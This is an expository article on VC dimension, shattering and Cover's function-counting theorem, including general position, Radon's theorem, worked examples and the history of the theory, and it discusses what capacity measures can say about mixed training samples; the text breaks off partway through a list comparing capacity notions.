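# VC dimension and shattering: what they measure about a classifier, and what they can say about mixed training data

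## Training error, true error and mixed data

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, measures how flexible a set of classifiers is. It is the size of the largest collection of points that the set can sort into two classes in every possible way. Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule learned from examples will hold for new cases, uses the VC dimension to bound how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training data. In 2024, neuroimaging researchers proposed also using measures of this kind as a sign that a training set mixes several populations.

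Both uses start from binary classification. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, gives the example of predicting from a student's average homework grade whether the student will pass the final exam. The grade is the input, x, and pass or fail is the label, y, which by convention is +1 or −1. The training sample is n such pairs from last year's students. A classifier is a function that assigns one of the two labels to every possible input, for instance "pass from 50 points upward". If the input is five separate assignment grades instead of one average, each student becomes a point in five-dimensional space. A natural choice is then a half-space classifier, which divides the space with a flat surface, called a hyperplane, and labels each point according to which side it is on. In two dimensions, the hyperplane is a line.

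The theory assumes that each pair of input and label is drawn independently from the same joint probability distribution P (i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed). As von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory*, the theory assumes nothing about the shape of P, only that P stays fixed and that the learner does not know it. The input does not have to determine the label. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, any classifier that guesses sex from height alone will be wrong about at least 40% of the people of that height.

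A classifier f then has two error rates:

- empirical error: the fraction of the n training pairs for which f(x) ≠ y;
- generalisation error: the probability that f(x) ≠ y for a new pair drawn from P.

The generalisation error is also called the true error or actual risk. The generalisation gap is the generalisation error minus the empirical error. Only the empirical error can be calculated, because the generalisation error depends on the unknown P. A learning method picks its classifier from a hypothesis class, such as all thresholds on the average grade or all half-space classifiers in five dimensions. The most direct method, called empirical risk minimisation, picks the member with the least empirical error. It works only if a small empirical error is evidence of a small generalisation error, and whether it is depends on the class.

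### A rule that memorises

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example in which the method fails completely, adapted here to exam grades. Suppose that grades are spread evenly from 0 to 100, finely enough that no two students share one, and that exactly the students with 50 or more pass. In a training sample of six students, those with 8, 21 and 37 points failed, and those with 58, 74 and 93 passed. The rule "if the grade is in the sample, return the recorded result; otherwise predict a pass" has an empirical error of zero, the lowest possible. But a new student's grade will almost surely not be in the sample, so the rule will predict a pass, which is wrong for the half of all students below 50. The generalisation error is therefore 1/2, the same as tossing a coin, and would be no lower with a sample of a million students.

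In the class of thresholds, "pass from t upward", every t above 37 and up to 58 also has zero empirical error on these six students. But these thresholds have a much lower true error than the previous rule. Even the worst of them errs only on new students between 37 and 50, who make up 13% of all new students.

Six students can be labelled pass or fail in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and the memorising method would reach zero empirical error on all 64 labellings. Although there are infinitely many thresholds, they can produce only seven of these labellings, one for each place where the cut can fall when the students are in order of grade. If coin tosses had decided the results, some threshold would have fitted them perfectly with probability 7/64, or about 11%. So a perfect fit by a threshold is some evidence that grades and results are connected, while a perfect fit by memorising is not, because it would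 have happened whatever the results were.

The same trouble arises from selection alone, without memorising. Seldin compares it to choosing an archer for a competition by a single trial shot. With enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bull's-eye by luck. If coin tosses decide ten students' results and a thousand rules guess them independently of one another, each rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one rule does so is about 62%. That rule will still be wrong half the time on new students. Seldin adds that the number of rules alone doesn't determine this risk, because similar rules are lucky on the same samples. The risk depends on how differently the rules can behave on the data, which is why the theory counts labellings. A capacity measure quantifies how many different labellings a hypothesis class can produce, or how well the class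 can fit random labels.

Specialists once disputed whether a probabilistic statement that is true of every decision rule must also be true of the rule an algorithm picks. *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2015) recounts an argument in Moscow in the summer of 1965 in which the professor Yakov Khurgin held that it must. Alexey Chervonenkis, one of the two founders of the theory, replied that the chance that a person met at random in Moscow has syphilis may be one in 100,000, but it is much higher at a Moscow venereal clinic, and he compared looking for the best rule to going to the clinic.

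A rich class can still generalise well. The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new student the result of the training student with the closest grade, also has zero empirical error on any sample without duplicates. On the six students above, it puts the boundary at 47.5, halfway between 37 and 58, and errs on only 2.5% of new cases. It does worse with noisy labels. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf work out a case in which every input has label +1 with probability 0.9. The best possible classifier then errs 10% of the time and nearest neighbour about 18%, however large the sample. Nearest neighbour has zero empirical error in both cases, so empirical error cannot be used to distinguish them.

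### Mixed samples

Now suppose that the students come from two schools, A and B. Pooling them does not in general violate the i.i.d. assumption. If each student comes from A with probability 0.7 and from B with probability 0.3, independently of the others, then every draw has the same distribution, the mixture P = 0.7 P_A + 0.3 P_B. Similarly, von Luxburg and Schölkopf treat a large collection of digit images from many writers as an independent sample from the population of all handwritten digits. Their counterexample is drug discovery, where chemists choose by hand the few compounds they can afford to test, so the labelled compounds are not a random sample from any population.

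For a mixture, the generalisation error is an average of the groups' error rates, weighted by their proportions. If a classifier errs on 5% of students from A and 40% of students from B, its generalisation error on the mixture is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 15.5%. A bound on the gap between training error and generalisation error applies to that average, not to B alone or to next year's students if the proportions shift. The assumption of independent and identically distributed draws fails when an investigator takes exactly 70 students from A and then 30 from B (the draws are still independent, but not identically distributed), or when one student enters the sample several times.

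People call a sample like this heterogeneous, and the word covers at least four different situations.

A sample can have more or fewer modes, or clusters, than sources. A source is a population, site or instrument that contributes part of the sample. At a single school, the students who do their homework may score around 80 points and those who copy it at the last minute around 40, so the distribution from one source has two modes. If the students at two schools all score around 65, the two sources share one mode.

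Sources can also differ in their inputs while the rule that links input to label stays the same. School B may have stronger students, and so higher grades, while a student with 60 points has the same chance of passing at either school. When the training data and the data the classifier will be used on differ in this way, the difference is called covariate shift.

The schools may instead differ in their labelling rules. Suppose grades are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at both schools, but students pass from 50 at A and only from 70 at B. Within each school, a threshold on the grade makes no errors. If the schools are pooled in equal parts, half of the students between 50 and 70 pass and half fail, so no classifier that uses only the grade can get below 10% error. The pooled grades are still spread evenly, so a search for clusters would find nothing. In practice, inputs and labelling rules often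 differ together. If B's teachers add ten points to every homework grade, B's grades run higher, and a 60 at B predicts a worse exam result than a 60 at A.

The last situation arises when a sample is split after collection. Researchers with little data often use K-fold cross-validation: they divide the sample into K parts, or folds, train on all but one, test on the remaining one, and repeat until each fold has been the test set. If 20 students, four of them from school B, are divided at random into five folds of four, at least two folds will contain nobody from B about three times out of four. That alone will make the measured error vary from fold to fold. Seldin recommends shuffling the data before any split unless the order carries information worth keeping. Without shuffling, a file that lists school A first and B last would put all the B students in the final fold. Uneven folds result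 from how the sample is divided, and they occur even in i.i.d. samples.

The four are easy to confuse. In *Is K-fold Cross Validation the Best Model Selection Method for Machine Learning?*, Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues (2024) discuss different cohorts, distributions with unequal modes and results that depend on the folds as parts of one replication problem. Their concern is neuroimaging, where samples are small and often come from several laboratories. In one of their simulations, two laboratories enrol different participants but draw them from the same pair of bell-shaped distributions. With samples of 20, about half of such laboratories would report accuracies above 95% and the other half around 85%, when the true figure is near 90%. Because the distributions are the same, the disagreement comes from sample size alone. Variable results are therefore weak evidence of mixed sources,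 at least in samples this small.

### Where the theory came from

Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, counted the labellings that hyperplanes and related surfaces can produce, and concluded that a family of surfaces with d degrees of freedom has a natural capacity of 2d patterns. In Moscow, Vladimir Vapnik and Chervonenkis studied the more general problem of uniform convergence, in which empirical error approaches generalisation error for all classifiers in a class at once, including the one the learner chooses. They had their main results in 1966 and announced them in 1968 in a three-page note, which Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, regards as the true beginning of statistical learning theory. Gammerman and Vovk report that the probabilist Boris Gnedenko, who was given the note to read before publication, told the two that their work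 was not statistics. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) published the proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*. In computer science, Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, called a class learnable if an algorithm can, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially, find with high probability a rule that is almost always right, whatever the distribution of the examples. In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, connected Valiant's definition to Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work. They set aside the limit on computing time and proved that a class is learnable from a sample whose size does not depend on the distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite. They also gave the VC dimension its present name; Vapnik had called it capacity, after Cover's similar notion.

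This work raises two questions for someone with a pooled training set. The first is how a bound on the capacity of a hypothesis class bounds the gap between training error and true error. The second is whether capacity can also be used to detect that the set is heterogeneous, and if so, in which of the four senses.

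## General position and the number of ways to split points with a hyperplane

Thresholds on a single grade produce only seven of the 64 labellings of six students. If each student has two grades, the students are points in the plane, and a half-space classifier separates them with a line. The number of labellings that lines can produce depends partly on how the points are arranged. Lines can produce all eight labellings of three points that form a triangle, but if the three points lie on one line, no line can separate the middle one from the outer two. A point set without such alignments is in general position. For these sets, the number of labellings that half-spaces can produce depends only on the number of points and the dimension of the space.

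In this section, N stands for the number of points and n for the number of dimensions.

### Two definitions

A hyperplane in n dimensions consists of the points x for which w·x = t. Here w is a list of n weights, w·x is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and t is the offset. The classifier assigns +1 where w·x is greater than t and −1 where it is smaller. If t = 0, the hyperplane passes through the origin.

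Points in n-dimensional space are in linear general position if every subset of n or fewer of them is linearly independent, meaning that no point in the subset is a weighted sum of the others. When there are at least n points, this is equivalent to requiring that no hyperplane through the origin contains n of them. This is the right condition for classifiers without an offset.

Points in n-dimensional space are in affine general position if no n+1 of them lie on one hyperplane, whether or not it passes through the origin. In the plane, this means no three points on a line, and in three dimensions, no four on a plane. To cover very small sets, Perles and Sigron (2014), in *Strong General Position*, require every n+1 or fewer points to be affinely independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1. This is the right condition for classifiers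 with an offset.

Authors often write just "general position", and Matoušek (2003), in *Introduction to Discrete Geometry*, warns that the meaning of the phrase is not fully standard. Linear and affine general position already differ for three points in the plane, (1,0), (1,1) and (1,2). None is a multiple of another, so every pair is linearly independent and the set is in linear general position. But all three lie on the line x₁ = 1, so the set is not in affine general position. Since (1,1) is the midpoint of the other two, the value of w·x − t there is the average of its values at (1,0) and (1,2), so it is positive when both are positive and negative when both are negative. Lines can therefore produce only six of the eight labellings.

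Points can also be in affine general position without being in linear general position. For example, (1,0), (2,0) and (0,1) form a triangle, so they are in affine general position, and lines that need not pass through the origin produce all eight labellings. But (2,0) is twice (1,0), so no line through the origin can separate those two.

Appending a coordinate equal to 1 to every point and −t to the weights turns the affine case into the linear one. Since (w, −t)·(x, 1) = w·x − t, a hyperplane with an offset in n dimensions becomes a hyperplane through the origin in n+1 dimensions. Matoušek notes that the original points are affinely dependent exactly when the extended ones are linearly dependent. So a set is in affine general position in n dimensions exactly when the extended set is in linear general position in n+1. The three points on the vertical line, for example, become (1,0,1), (1,1,1)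 and (1,2,1), which are linearly dependent because the first plus the third is twice the second.

Anyone using a formula from this literature therefore has to check which kind of hyperplane it covers. In neuroimaging, for example, *Statistical Agnostic Mapping* (Gorriz, 2019) uses an error bound based on the count for hyperplanes through the origin.

### Cover's count

Cover's function-counting theorem gives that count. If N points in n dimensions are in linear general position, hyperplanes through the origin produce exactly

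C(N, n) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose n−1)]

labellings, where (a choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of a, and is zero if k is larger than a.

The proof adds one point at a time. Suppose that hyperplanes through the origin produce C(N, n) labellings of the first N points, and add a new point z. Every old labelling extends to at least one labelling of all N+1 points, since a hyperplane that produces it can also give z a label. Some old labellings extend to two, because z can get either label. This happens exactly when some hyperplane through both the origin and z produces the old labelling:

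- If there is such a hyperplane, tilting it very slightly one way or the other puts z on either side and leaves the old labels alone.
- If z can get either label, there are weights u that produce the old labelling with z on the positive side, and weights v that produce it with z on the negative side. Now change u gradually into v along a straight line. Every set of weights on the way is an average of u and v, so it gives the old points the same labels. The value at z goes from positive to negative, so somewhere it is zero, and there the hyperplane passes through z.

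It remains to count the old labellings that hyperplanes through z produce. The weights of such a hyperplane are perpendicular to z, so the component of a point in the direction of z has no effect on its label. Removing that component projects the N old points into a space of n−1 dimensions, where they are again in linear general position. Hyperplanes through the origin of that space produce C(N, n−1) labellings. Therefore

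C(N+1, n) = C(N, n) + C(N, n−1).

A single point has two labellings, so C(1, n) = 2 for every n from 1 up, and C(N, 0) = 0. These values and the recursion determine everything else:

| Dimensions n | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 5 | N = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 22 | 32 |
| All labellings | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

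Each entry is the sum of the entry to its left and the one above that. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) derives the formula from this recursion by counting routes back through such a table. Going from N points down to one takes N−1 steps, and each step either keeps the dimension or lowers it by one, so (N−1 choose k) routes lower it k times. Each of these routes ends at C(1, n−k), which is 2 as long as at least one dimension is left (k from 0 to n−1). Adding up these values over all the routes gives Cover's sum.

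For classifiers with an offset, the appended coordinate adds one dimension. If N points in n dimensions are in affine general position, half-space classifiers produce

C(N, n+1) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose n)]

labellings. In the plane this comes to 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8 of 8 labellings for three points, 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of 16 for four, and 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32 of 64 for six. On a single grade, where n = 1, it comes to 2N, or 12 labellings for six students. The thresholds of the form "pass from t upward" gave seven. A half-space classifier can also pass the students below t, which gives another seven, but "everyone passes" and "everyone fails" occur in both lists.

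Rearranging points does not change the number of labellings that hyperplanes can produce, as long as the points stay in general position. For example, lines miss two labellings of any four such points in the plane. If the points form a convex quadrilateral, the missing labellings are those that give opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different ones. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the missing labellings are those that give the inner point a different label from the rest. Perles and Sigron point out that the corners of a regular polygon with an even number of sides are in general position, although its opposite sides are parallel and its main diagonals all cross at one point. Lines therefore produce 32 labellings of the corners of a regular hexagon, the same number as for any other six points in general position in the plane.

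The formula is older than the study of classifiers. For a given point x, the weights w with w·x = 0 form a hyperplane in the space of all weights. N points give N such hyperplanes, which divide that space into regions. Two sets of weights produce the same labelling exactly when they lie in the same region, so the number of labellings equals the number of regions. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit the count of regions to Jakob Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Ludwig Schläfli, who extended it to any number of dimensions. They also give J. G. Wendel's result that if N points fall independently and uniformly on a sphere in n dimensions, the chance that some hemisphere contains them all is C(N, n)/2^N. For four points on an ordinary sphere, that chance is 14/16, or 7/8.

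### Half of all labellings

Let d be the number of free weights, which is n for hyperplanes through the origin and n+1 for hyperplanes with an offset. The fraction of labellings that hyperplanes can produce is C(N, d)/2^N. By Cover's formula, this fraction equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N−1 tosses of a fair coin.

If N is at most d, there are too few tosses for d heads, so the fraction is 1 and every labelling is separable. Once N exceeds d, some labellings are not separable. If N = 2d, there are 2d−1 tosses, so exactly one of heads and tails comes up fewer than d times. Each is equally likely to be the one that does, so the fraction is exactly 1/2. For lines in the plane with an offset, d = 3, so lines separate all labellings of three points and half the labellings of six.

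Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives 2d another meaning. Points arrive one at a time, each labeled by a coin toss, until no hyperplane can separate the two classes. The largest number of points that were still separable has the same distribution as the number of tosses needed to get d heads, so its mean and median are both 2d. Cover therefore proposed a capacity of 2d patterns, which agreed with earlier experiments by others.

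When the number of weights d is large, the fraction of labellings that a hyperplane can separate falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the number of points N passes through a narrow range around 2d. In *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, Orhan (2014) derives a normal approximation, in which this fraction is close to the probability that a standard normal variable is below (2d − N)/√N. In 100 dimensions with an offset, d is 101. Hyperplanes can separate every labelling of 101 points, all but roughly one in 100,000 labellings of 150 points, half the labellings of 202 points, and about 0.1% of the labellings of 250 points.

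The numbers d and 2d measure different things, although people have called both "capacity". The first corresponds to the VC dimension and the second to Cover's capacity, which Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) contrast in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*. The VC dimension is the largest N for which the class can shatter at least one set of N points, that is, produce all 2^N labellings. Cover's capacity is the largest N for which the class can produce at least half of the labellings on almost every set of N points. For hyperplanes and points in general position, Cover's capacity is twice the VC dimension, but Häberle and Bölcskei note that in general neither has to bound the other.

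The fraction also shows when perfect separation is evidence that the measurements are related to the labels. If coin tosses decided the results of six students with two grades each, a line would still separate passes from fails half the time. For 20 such students, lines can produce 382 of about a million labellings, so a line would separate them about once in 2,700 samples. With 50 students and 100 measurements on each, a hyperplane would separate them every time.

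Cover's recursion also counts the labellings that leave a new point ambiguous, meaning that some hyperplanes that fit the training labels put it in one class and others put it in the other. By the argument in the proof, this happens exactly when a hyperplane through the new point fits the labels, which is true for C(N, d−1) of the C(N, d) separable labellings. For six students in the plane, that is 12 of 32. With many weights, nearly every separable labelling leaves a new point ambiguous if N is below 2d. Above 2d, the ambiguous share is about 1/(N/d − 1), so reducing it to 10% takes 11 training points per weight. These shares give the probability of ambiguity if all separable labellings are equally likely. Cover says that the analysis does not account for the way real data bunch by category, or for training methods that place the hyperplane midway between the classes.

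### Other surfaces

Cover's theorem also applies to curved boundaries whose equations are linear in their weights. A circle has an equation of the form a + bx₁ + cx₂ + e(x₁² + x₂²) = 0. Replacing each point by the four numbers 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁² + x₂² turns the circle into a hyperplane through the origin in four dimensions. Circles and lines together therefore produce C(6, 4) = 52 of the 64 labellings of six points, and all 16 labellings of four.

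For separation by circles, general position means that no four points lie on one circle or line. The corners of a square are in general position for lines but not for circles, because a circle passes through all four. No circle can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, because it would have to cross the circle through the corners four times, and two different circles cross at most twice.

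### When the assumption holds

If the points come independently from a distribution with a density, they are in general position with probability one. Suppose the points are drawn one at a time in the plane. Those already drawn determine finitely many lines, one through each pair. Together these lines have no area, so the next point falls on one of them with probability zero. In n dimensions the same holds for the hyperplanes through n earlier points. In Matoušek's algebraic version of the argument, n+1 points lie on a common hyperplane exactly when a certain determinant, a polynomial in their coordinates, is zero, and the zeros of a polynomial that is not zero everywhere have no volume. For the same reason, almost any tiny movement of the points removes an alignment.

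The argument needs only Cover's condition that each hyperplane has probability zero, so the distribution doesn't have to have a density. For example, the uniform distribution on a circle satisfies the condition for lines, but it has no density in the plane because the circle has no area.

This limits what we can learn from the count about a mixed sample. If the grades at schools A and B have different densities, the pooled grades still have a density, so lines can produce 32 labellings of six students whether the students come from one school or both.

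### Duplicates, discrete features and flat data

Recorded data are often not in general position. In a class of 30 students with two grades each, all whole numbers from 0 to 10, there are 121 possible pairs of grades. If all pairs are equally likely, the chance that at least two students have the same pair is about 98%. A classifier that uses only the grades must give those students the same label, so they count as one point.

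Discrete features cause alignments even when no two points are the same. Three yes-or-no answers place each person at one of the eight corners of a cube, and the four corners of each face lie on one plane. A plane can produce 104 of the 256 possible labellings of the cube's corners, compared with the 128 that Cover's formula gives for eight points in general position in space.

The count also falls when one feature depends on others. Suppose a file lists four assignment grades and their average as a fifth feature. The students then lie on a four-dimensional hyperplane in the five-dimensional space. If they are otherwise in general position, the formula still holds with four dimensions in place of five, as *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes for points that lie in a subspace. For 12 students, the number of separable labellings drops from 2,048 to 1,124, or from 50%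 to 27% of all labellings.

When only part of a sample is aligned, Häberle and Bölcskei bound the count using two numbers, computed after appending the extra coordinate 1 to each point. The rank r is the number of dimensions the points span, and s is the largest number such that every s of the points are linearly independent. If s and r are equal, the count is C(N, s). If s is smaller but not zero, the count lies strictly between C(N, s) and C(N, r). For example, if three points lie on a line in the plane and a fourth lies off it, then s = 2 and r = 3, so the count is between 8 and 14. The exact count is 12, because no line can separate the middle of the three points from the outer two, whichever label the fourth point has.

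Data that occupy fewer dimensions than they have coordinates do not always lower the count, as the circle shows. According to Häberle and Bölcskei, linear general position fails with positive probability only if a part of the data with positive measure lies in a lower-dimensional subspace. If the data consist of several such flat pieces, the largest sample size at which almost every sample has at least half its labellings separable is twice the dimension of the lowest-dimensional piece. This is because samples that fall entirely in that piece have the fewest separable labellings and occur with positive probability. A pooled sample could have this structure if one laboratory's instrument always recorded two of the measurements as equal. But data from a single source can also consist of several flat pieces, and two sources can share one.

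## Shattering and the VC dimension

Lines in the plane can produce every labelling of some sets of three points, but they can't do this for any set of four, so their VC dimension is three. Some classes can produce every labelling of arbitrarily large sets, so their VC dimension is infinite.

A hypothesis class shatters a finite set of points if, for every labelling of the set, some classifier in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If the class shatters sets of every size, its VC dimension is infinite.

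Many authors describe a classifier by the region where it assigns +1. A class of regions then shatters a set S if, for every subset of S, some region in the class contains that subset and no other point of S. This is the same definition, and it is easier to use for shapes such as rectangles and balls.

### One set for the lower bound, every set for the upper

We can read the definition as a game. Alice chooses d points, Bob labels them however he likes, and Alice must then find a classifier in the class that fits his labels. The VC dimension is the largest d for which Alice can always win. She may choose the most convenient points, but she has to choose them before she sees the labels.

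To prove that the VC dimension is at least d, it is therefore enough to find one set of d points that the class shatters. To prove that it is at most d, one has to show that the class shatters no set of d+1 points. Larger sets need no separate check, because a class that shatters a set also shatters all its subsets.

A class has VC dimension at most d only if it shatters no set of d+1 points. A common mistake is to draw this conclusion from a single set that the class fails to shatter. Lines cannot shatter three points in a row, for example, yet their VC dimension is 3. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto include the same warning for planes in three dimensions, which have VC dimension 4 although they cannot shatter four points on a common plane.

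The VC dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of classifiers in it, as Karlin (2017) notes in *Algorithms and Uncertainty*. This is because each labelling of the points needs a different classifier, so a class that shatters d points has at least 2^d members. A class of a thousand rules therefore has a VC dimension of at most 9.

The definition of VC dimension uses neither the training labels nor the distribution P. For example, half-space classifiers on two grades have VC dimension 3 whether the students come from school A, school B or both.

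### Thresholds, intervals and rectangles

The threshold rules "pass every grade of t or higher" have VC dimension 1. A single student passes if t is low enough and fails if t is higher. With two students, no threshold passes the one with the lower grade and fails the other. If the class of rules also includes the reversed ones, which pass everyone below t, it shatters any two different grades, and its VC dimension is 2.

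Intervals, which pass students whose grades lie between two limits a and b, also have VC dimension 2. With three students in order of grade, no interval passes the first and third but fails the second. Eleftheriou, Papadopoulos and Westhead (2025), in *Exact VC-Dimensions of Certain Geometric Set Systems*, extend this to unions of k intervals, whose VC dimension is 2k. Among 2k points, those labelled +1 form at most k runs, so one interval per run is enough. If 2k+1 points have alternating labels starting with +1, the points labelled +1 form k+1 runs, so k intervals are not enough.

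A rule that uses two grades per student might set a lower and an upper limit on each. It then passes the students whose grades lie in a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Such rectangles shatter the four points (0,1), (1,0), (0,−1) and (−1,0), since the smallest rectangle around any subset of them leaves out the others. They cannot shatter any set of five points. Among any five, a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point make up at most four, and every rectangle that contains these also contains the rest. The VC dimension is therefore 4, even though rectangles cannot shatter every set of four points. For example, they cannot shatter the corners of a square whose sides are parallel to the axes, because any rectangle that contains two opposite corners contains all four.

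### Half-spaces and Radon's theorem

Half-space classifiers with an offset have VC dimension n+1 in n dimensions. The lower bound holds because they can shatter the origin and the n points at distance 1 along the coordinate axes. For any labeling, we can set each weight to +1 if the point on that axis is labeled +1, and to −1 otherwise. We can then set the offset t to −1/2 if the origin is labeled +1, and to 1/2 otherwise. At the origin, w·x − t equals −t, which has the right sign. At each axis point, it equals the weight minus t, which has the same sign as the weight because t is half as large in magnitude.

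The upper bound follows from Radon's theorem: any n+2 points in n dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls intersect. The convex hull of a group is the set of all weighted averages of its points, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Karlin's proof uses the same device that turns affine general position into linear, an extra coordinate equal to 1:

1. The n+2 extended points lie in n+1 dimensions, so they are linearly dependent. There are numbers α₁, …, αₙ₊₂, not all zero, for which α₁x₁ + … + αₙ₊₂xₙ₊₂ = 0. Because of the extra coordinate, the α's also add up to 0.
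2. Put the points with positive α in group A and the others in group B. The positive α's add up to some number C greater than 0, and the negative ones to −C.
3. Move the terms of group B to the other side and divide by C. On the left is now a weighted average of the points in A, and on the right a weighted average of the points in B. They are equal, so the two hulls share a point.

Now suppose that a half-space classifier gave +1 to all of A and −1 to all of B. Then w·x − t would be positive at every point of A, and hence at every weighted average of those points. Likewise, it would be negative at every weighted average of the points of B. At the shared point it would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. So no half-space classifier produces this labelling, and the class of half-space classifiers cannot shatter n+2 points.

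For the corners of a square, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the α's are 1, −1, −1 and 1. The groups are the two pairs of opposite corners, and the shared point is the centre. For a triangle with a fourth point inside, one group is the inner point and the other is the triangle's three corners. In both cases, no line can separate the two groups. In n dimensions, Cover's count shows that hyperplanes can produce 2^(n+2) − 2 of the 2^(n+2) labellings of n+2 points in affine general position. The two missing labellings are Radon's split and its reverse. Cover's count applies only to points in general position, but an upper bound on the VC dimension has to rule out shattering for every arrangement of n+2 points, which Radon's argument does.

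For hyperplanes through the origin, the VC dimension is n if all classifiers treat points on the hyperplane the same way, for example by always labeling them +1. If the class contains both conventions, the origin itself can get either label, and the VC dimension rises to n+1. *VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning* (Do, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) points out this detail, which textbooks generally omit.

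### Convex polygons

The class of convex polygons in the plane has infinite VC dimension because it shatters any finite set of points on a circle. For any subset of three or more points, the polygon with those points as its corners contains none of the others. For any subset of one or two, a thin enough polygon contains only those points.

Convex polygons still cannot shatter many small sets. If one of four points lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, every convex polygon that contains the three also contains the fourth. An infinite VC dimension means that at least one set of every size is shattered, though most sets may not be.

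### One parameter and an infinite VC dimension

The VC dimension looks like a count of adjustable parameters. A threshold has one cut-off, an interval has two ends, a rectangle has four sides, and a half-space classifier has n weights and an offset. Convex polygons also fit this pattern, since they can have any number of corners.

The standard counterexample is a class with a single parameter, w. Its classifiers assign +1 to a positive number x if sin(wx) > 0, and −1 otherwise. For any n, this class shatters the first n points of the sequence 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on.

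To see why, let w = πk. For any positive z that is not a whole number, sin(πz) is positive if the whole part of z is even and negative if it is odd. The label of x therefore depends only on whether the whole part of kx is even or odd. We can choose the digits of k to give each point the label we want. The last digit is 1, which ensures that kx is never a whole number at these points. The tens digit is 0 if the point 0.1 should get +1, and 1 if it should get −1. The hundreds digit does the same for 0.01, the thousands digit for 0.001, and so on. Multiplying k by 0.1 moves the decimal point one place, so the tens digit becomes the last digit of the whole part and determines whether it is even or odd. Multiplying by 0.01 does this with the hundreds digit.

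For example, suppose the first five points should get −1, +1, +1, −1 and −1. Then k = 110011. At x = 0.1, kx is 11001.1, whose whole part is odd, so the label is −1. At x = 0.01, kx is 1100.11, whose whole part is even, so the label is +1. The other three points work the same way.

The single parameter stores a list of labels in its digits, and it needs as many digits as there are labels. Limited precision therefore makes the VC dimension finite. If a computer stores w in 32 bits, the class has at most 2³² classifiers, so its VC dimension is at most 32. Limiting the size of w has a similar effect. If w is positive and at most 100π, and the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the label of each point changes at most 100 times as w grows. Ten points then receive at most 1,001 of their 1,024 possible labellings, so the VC dimension is at most 9.

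The number of parameters can also be higher than the VC dimension. The rule "pass from a + b upward" has two parameters, but it is still a threshold, so its VC dimension is 1. Do and colleagues give a natural case in which the number of parameters is lower than the VC dimension. They consider balls under taxicab distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two points' coordinates. In n dimensions, such a ball has n+1 parameters, the coordinates of its centre and its radius, but the VC dimension of these balls is at least roughly 5n/3.

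### Definitions that require general position

Some accounts, including the neuroimaging paper by Gorriz and colleagues, define the VC dimension using only point sets in general position. The usual definition has no such condition. For instance, Sorrell's *VC Dimension and PAC Learnability* (2026) defines shattering for any finite set of inputs.

For half-space classifiers with an offset, requiring affine general position does not change the VC dimension, because every set that half-spaces shatter already meets the condition. If some points in a set are affinely dependent, there are numbers α, not all zero, that add up to 0 and make the weighted sum of those points 0. By Radon's argument, the points can then be split into two groups that no hyperplane separates, so half-spaces do not shatter the set. Requiring linear general position does exclude some shattered sets, such as any that contain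 the origin, but it leaves others of size n+1, so the VC dimension is again the same. Gorriz and colleagues derive their bounds for linear classifiers, so their restriction does no harm there.

For other classes, requiring the points to be in affine general position can change the VC dimension from infinite to finite. One such class uses the line in the plane on which both grades are equal. For every finite set of points on this line, the class contains the classifier that gives +1 to exactly those points and −1 to everything else. This class shatters every finite set on the line, so its VC dimension is infinite. Under the restricted definition it would be 2, because a point off the line always gets −1 and a set in affine general position has at most two points on the line.

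The infinite value is the useful one, because a finite VC dimension bounds the generalisation gap for every distribution, and a value of 2 would imply a bound that does not hold. Suppose that a teacher copies the first grade into the second column, so that all students lie on this line, and that everyone passes the exam. If no two students share a grade, the classifier that gives +1 to exactly the students in the sample has zero empirical error but is wrong about practically every new student. The problem would not arise if the two grades had a joint density, because a sample would then almost never contain a point on the line.

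Eleftheriou and colleagues studied a less artificial class that the restriction also affects. Each region is a line, and a classifier gives +1 to the points exactly on it. These regions shatter any two points but never three, because if a line contains all three points, no line contains exactly two of them. The VC dimension is therefore 2. Eleftheriou and colleagues proved that it is 5 for unions of two lines and 9 for unions of three. If two lines cover five points, at least three of the points lie on one line, so the largest sets that these unions shatter are never in general position. If general position were required, the values would be 4 and 6, since each line could cover only two points.

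### Every set, or almost every set

A researcher may still want to know how a class behaves on typical point sets instead of the most favourable ones. Sontag, in *Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets*, a conference paper from 1990, compared three numbers:

- the largest size at which the class shatters at least one set, which is the VC dimension;
- the largest size at which it shatters every set;
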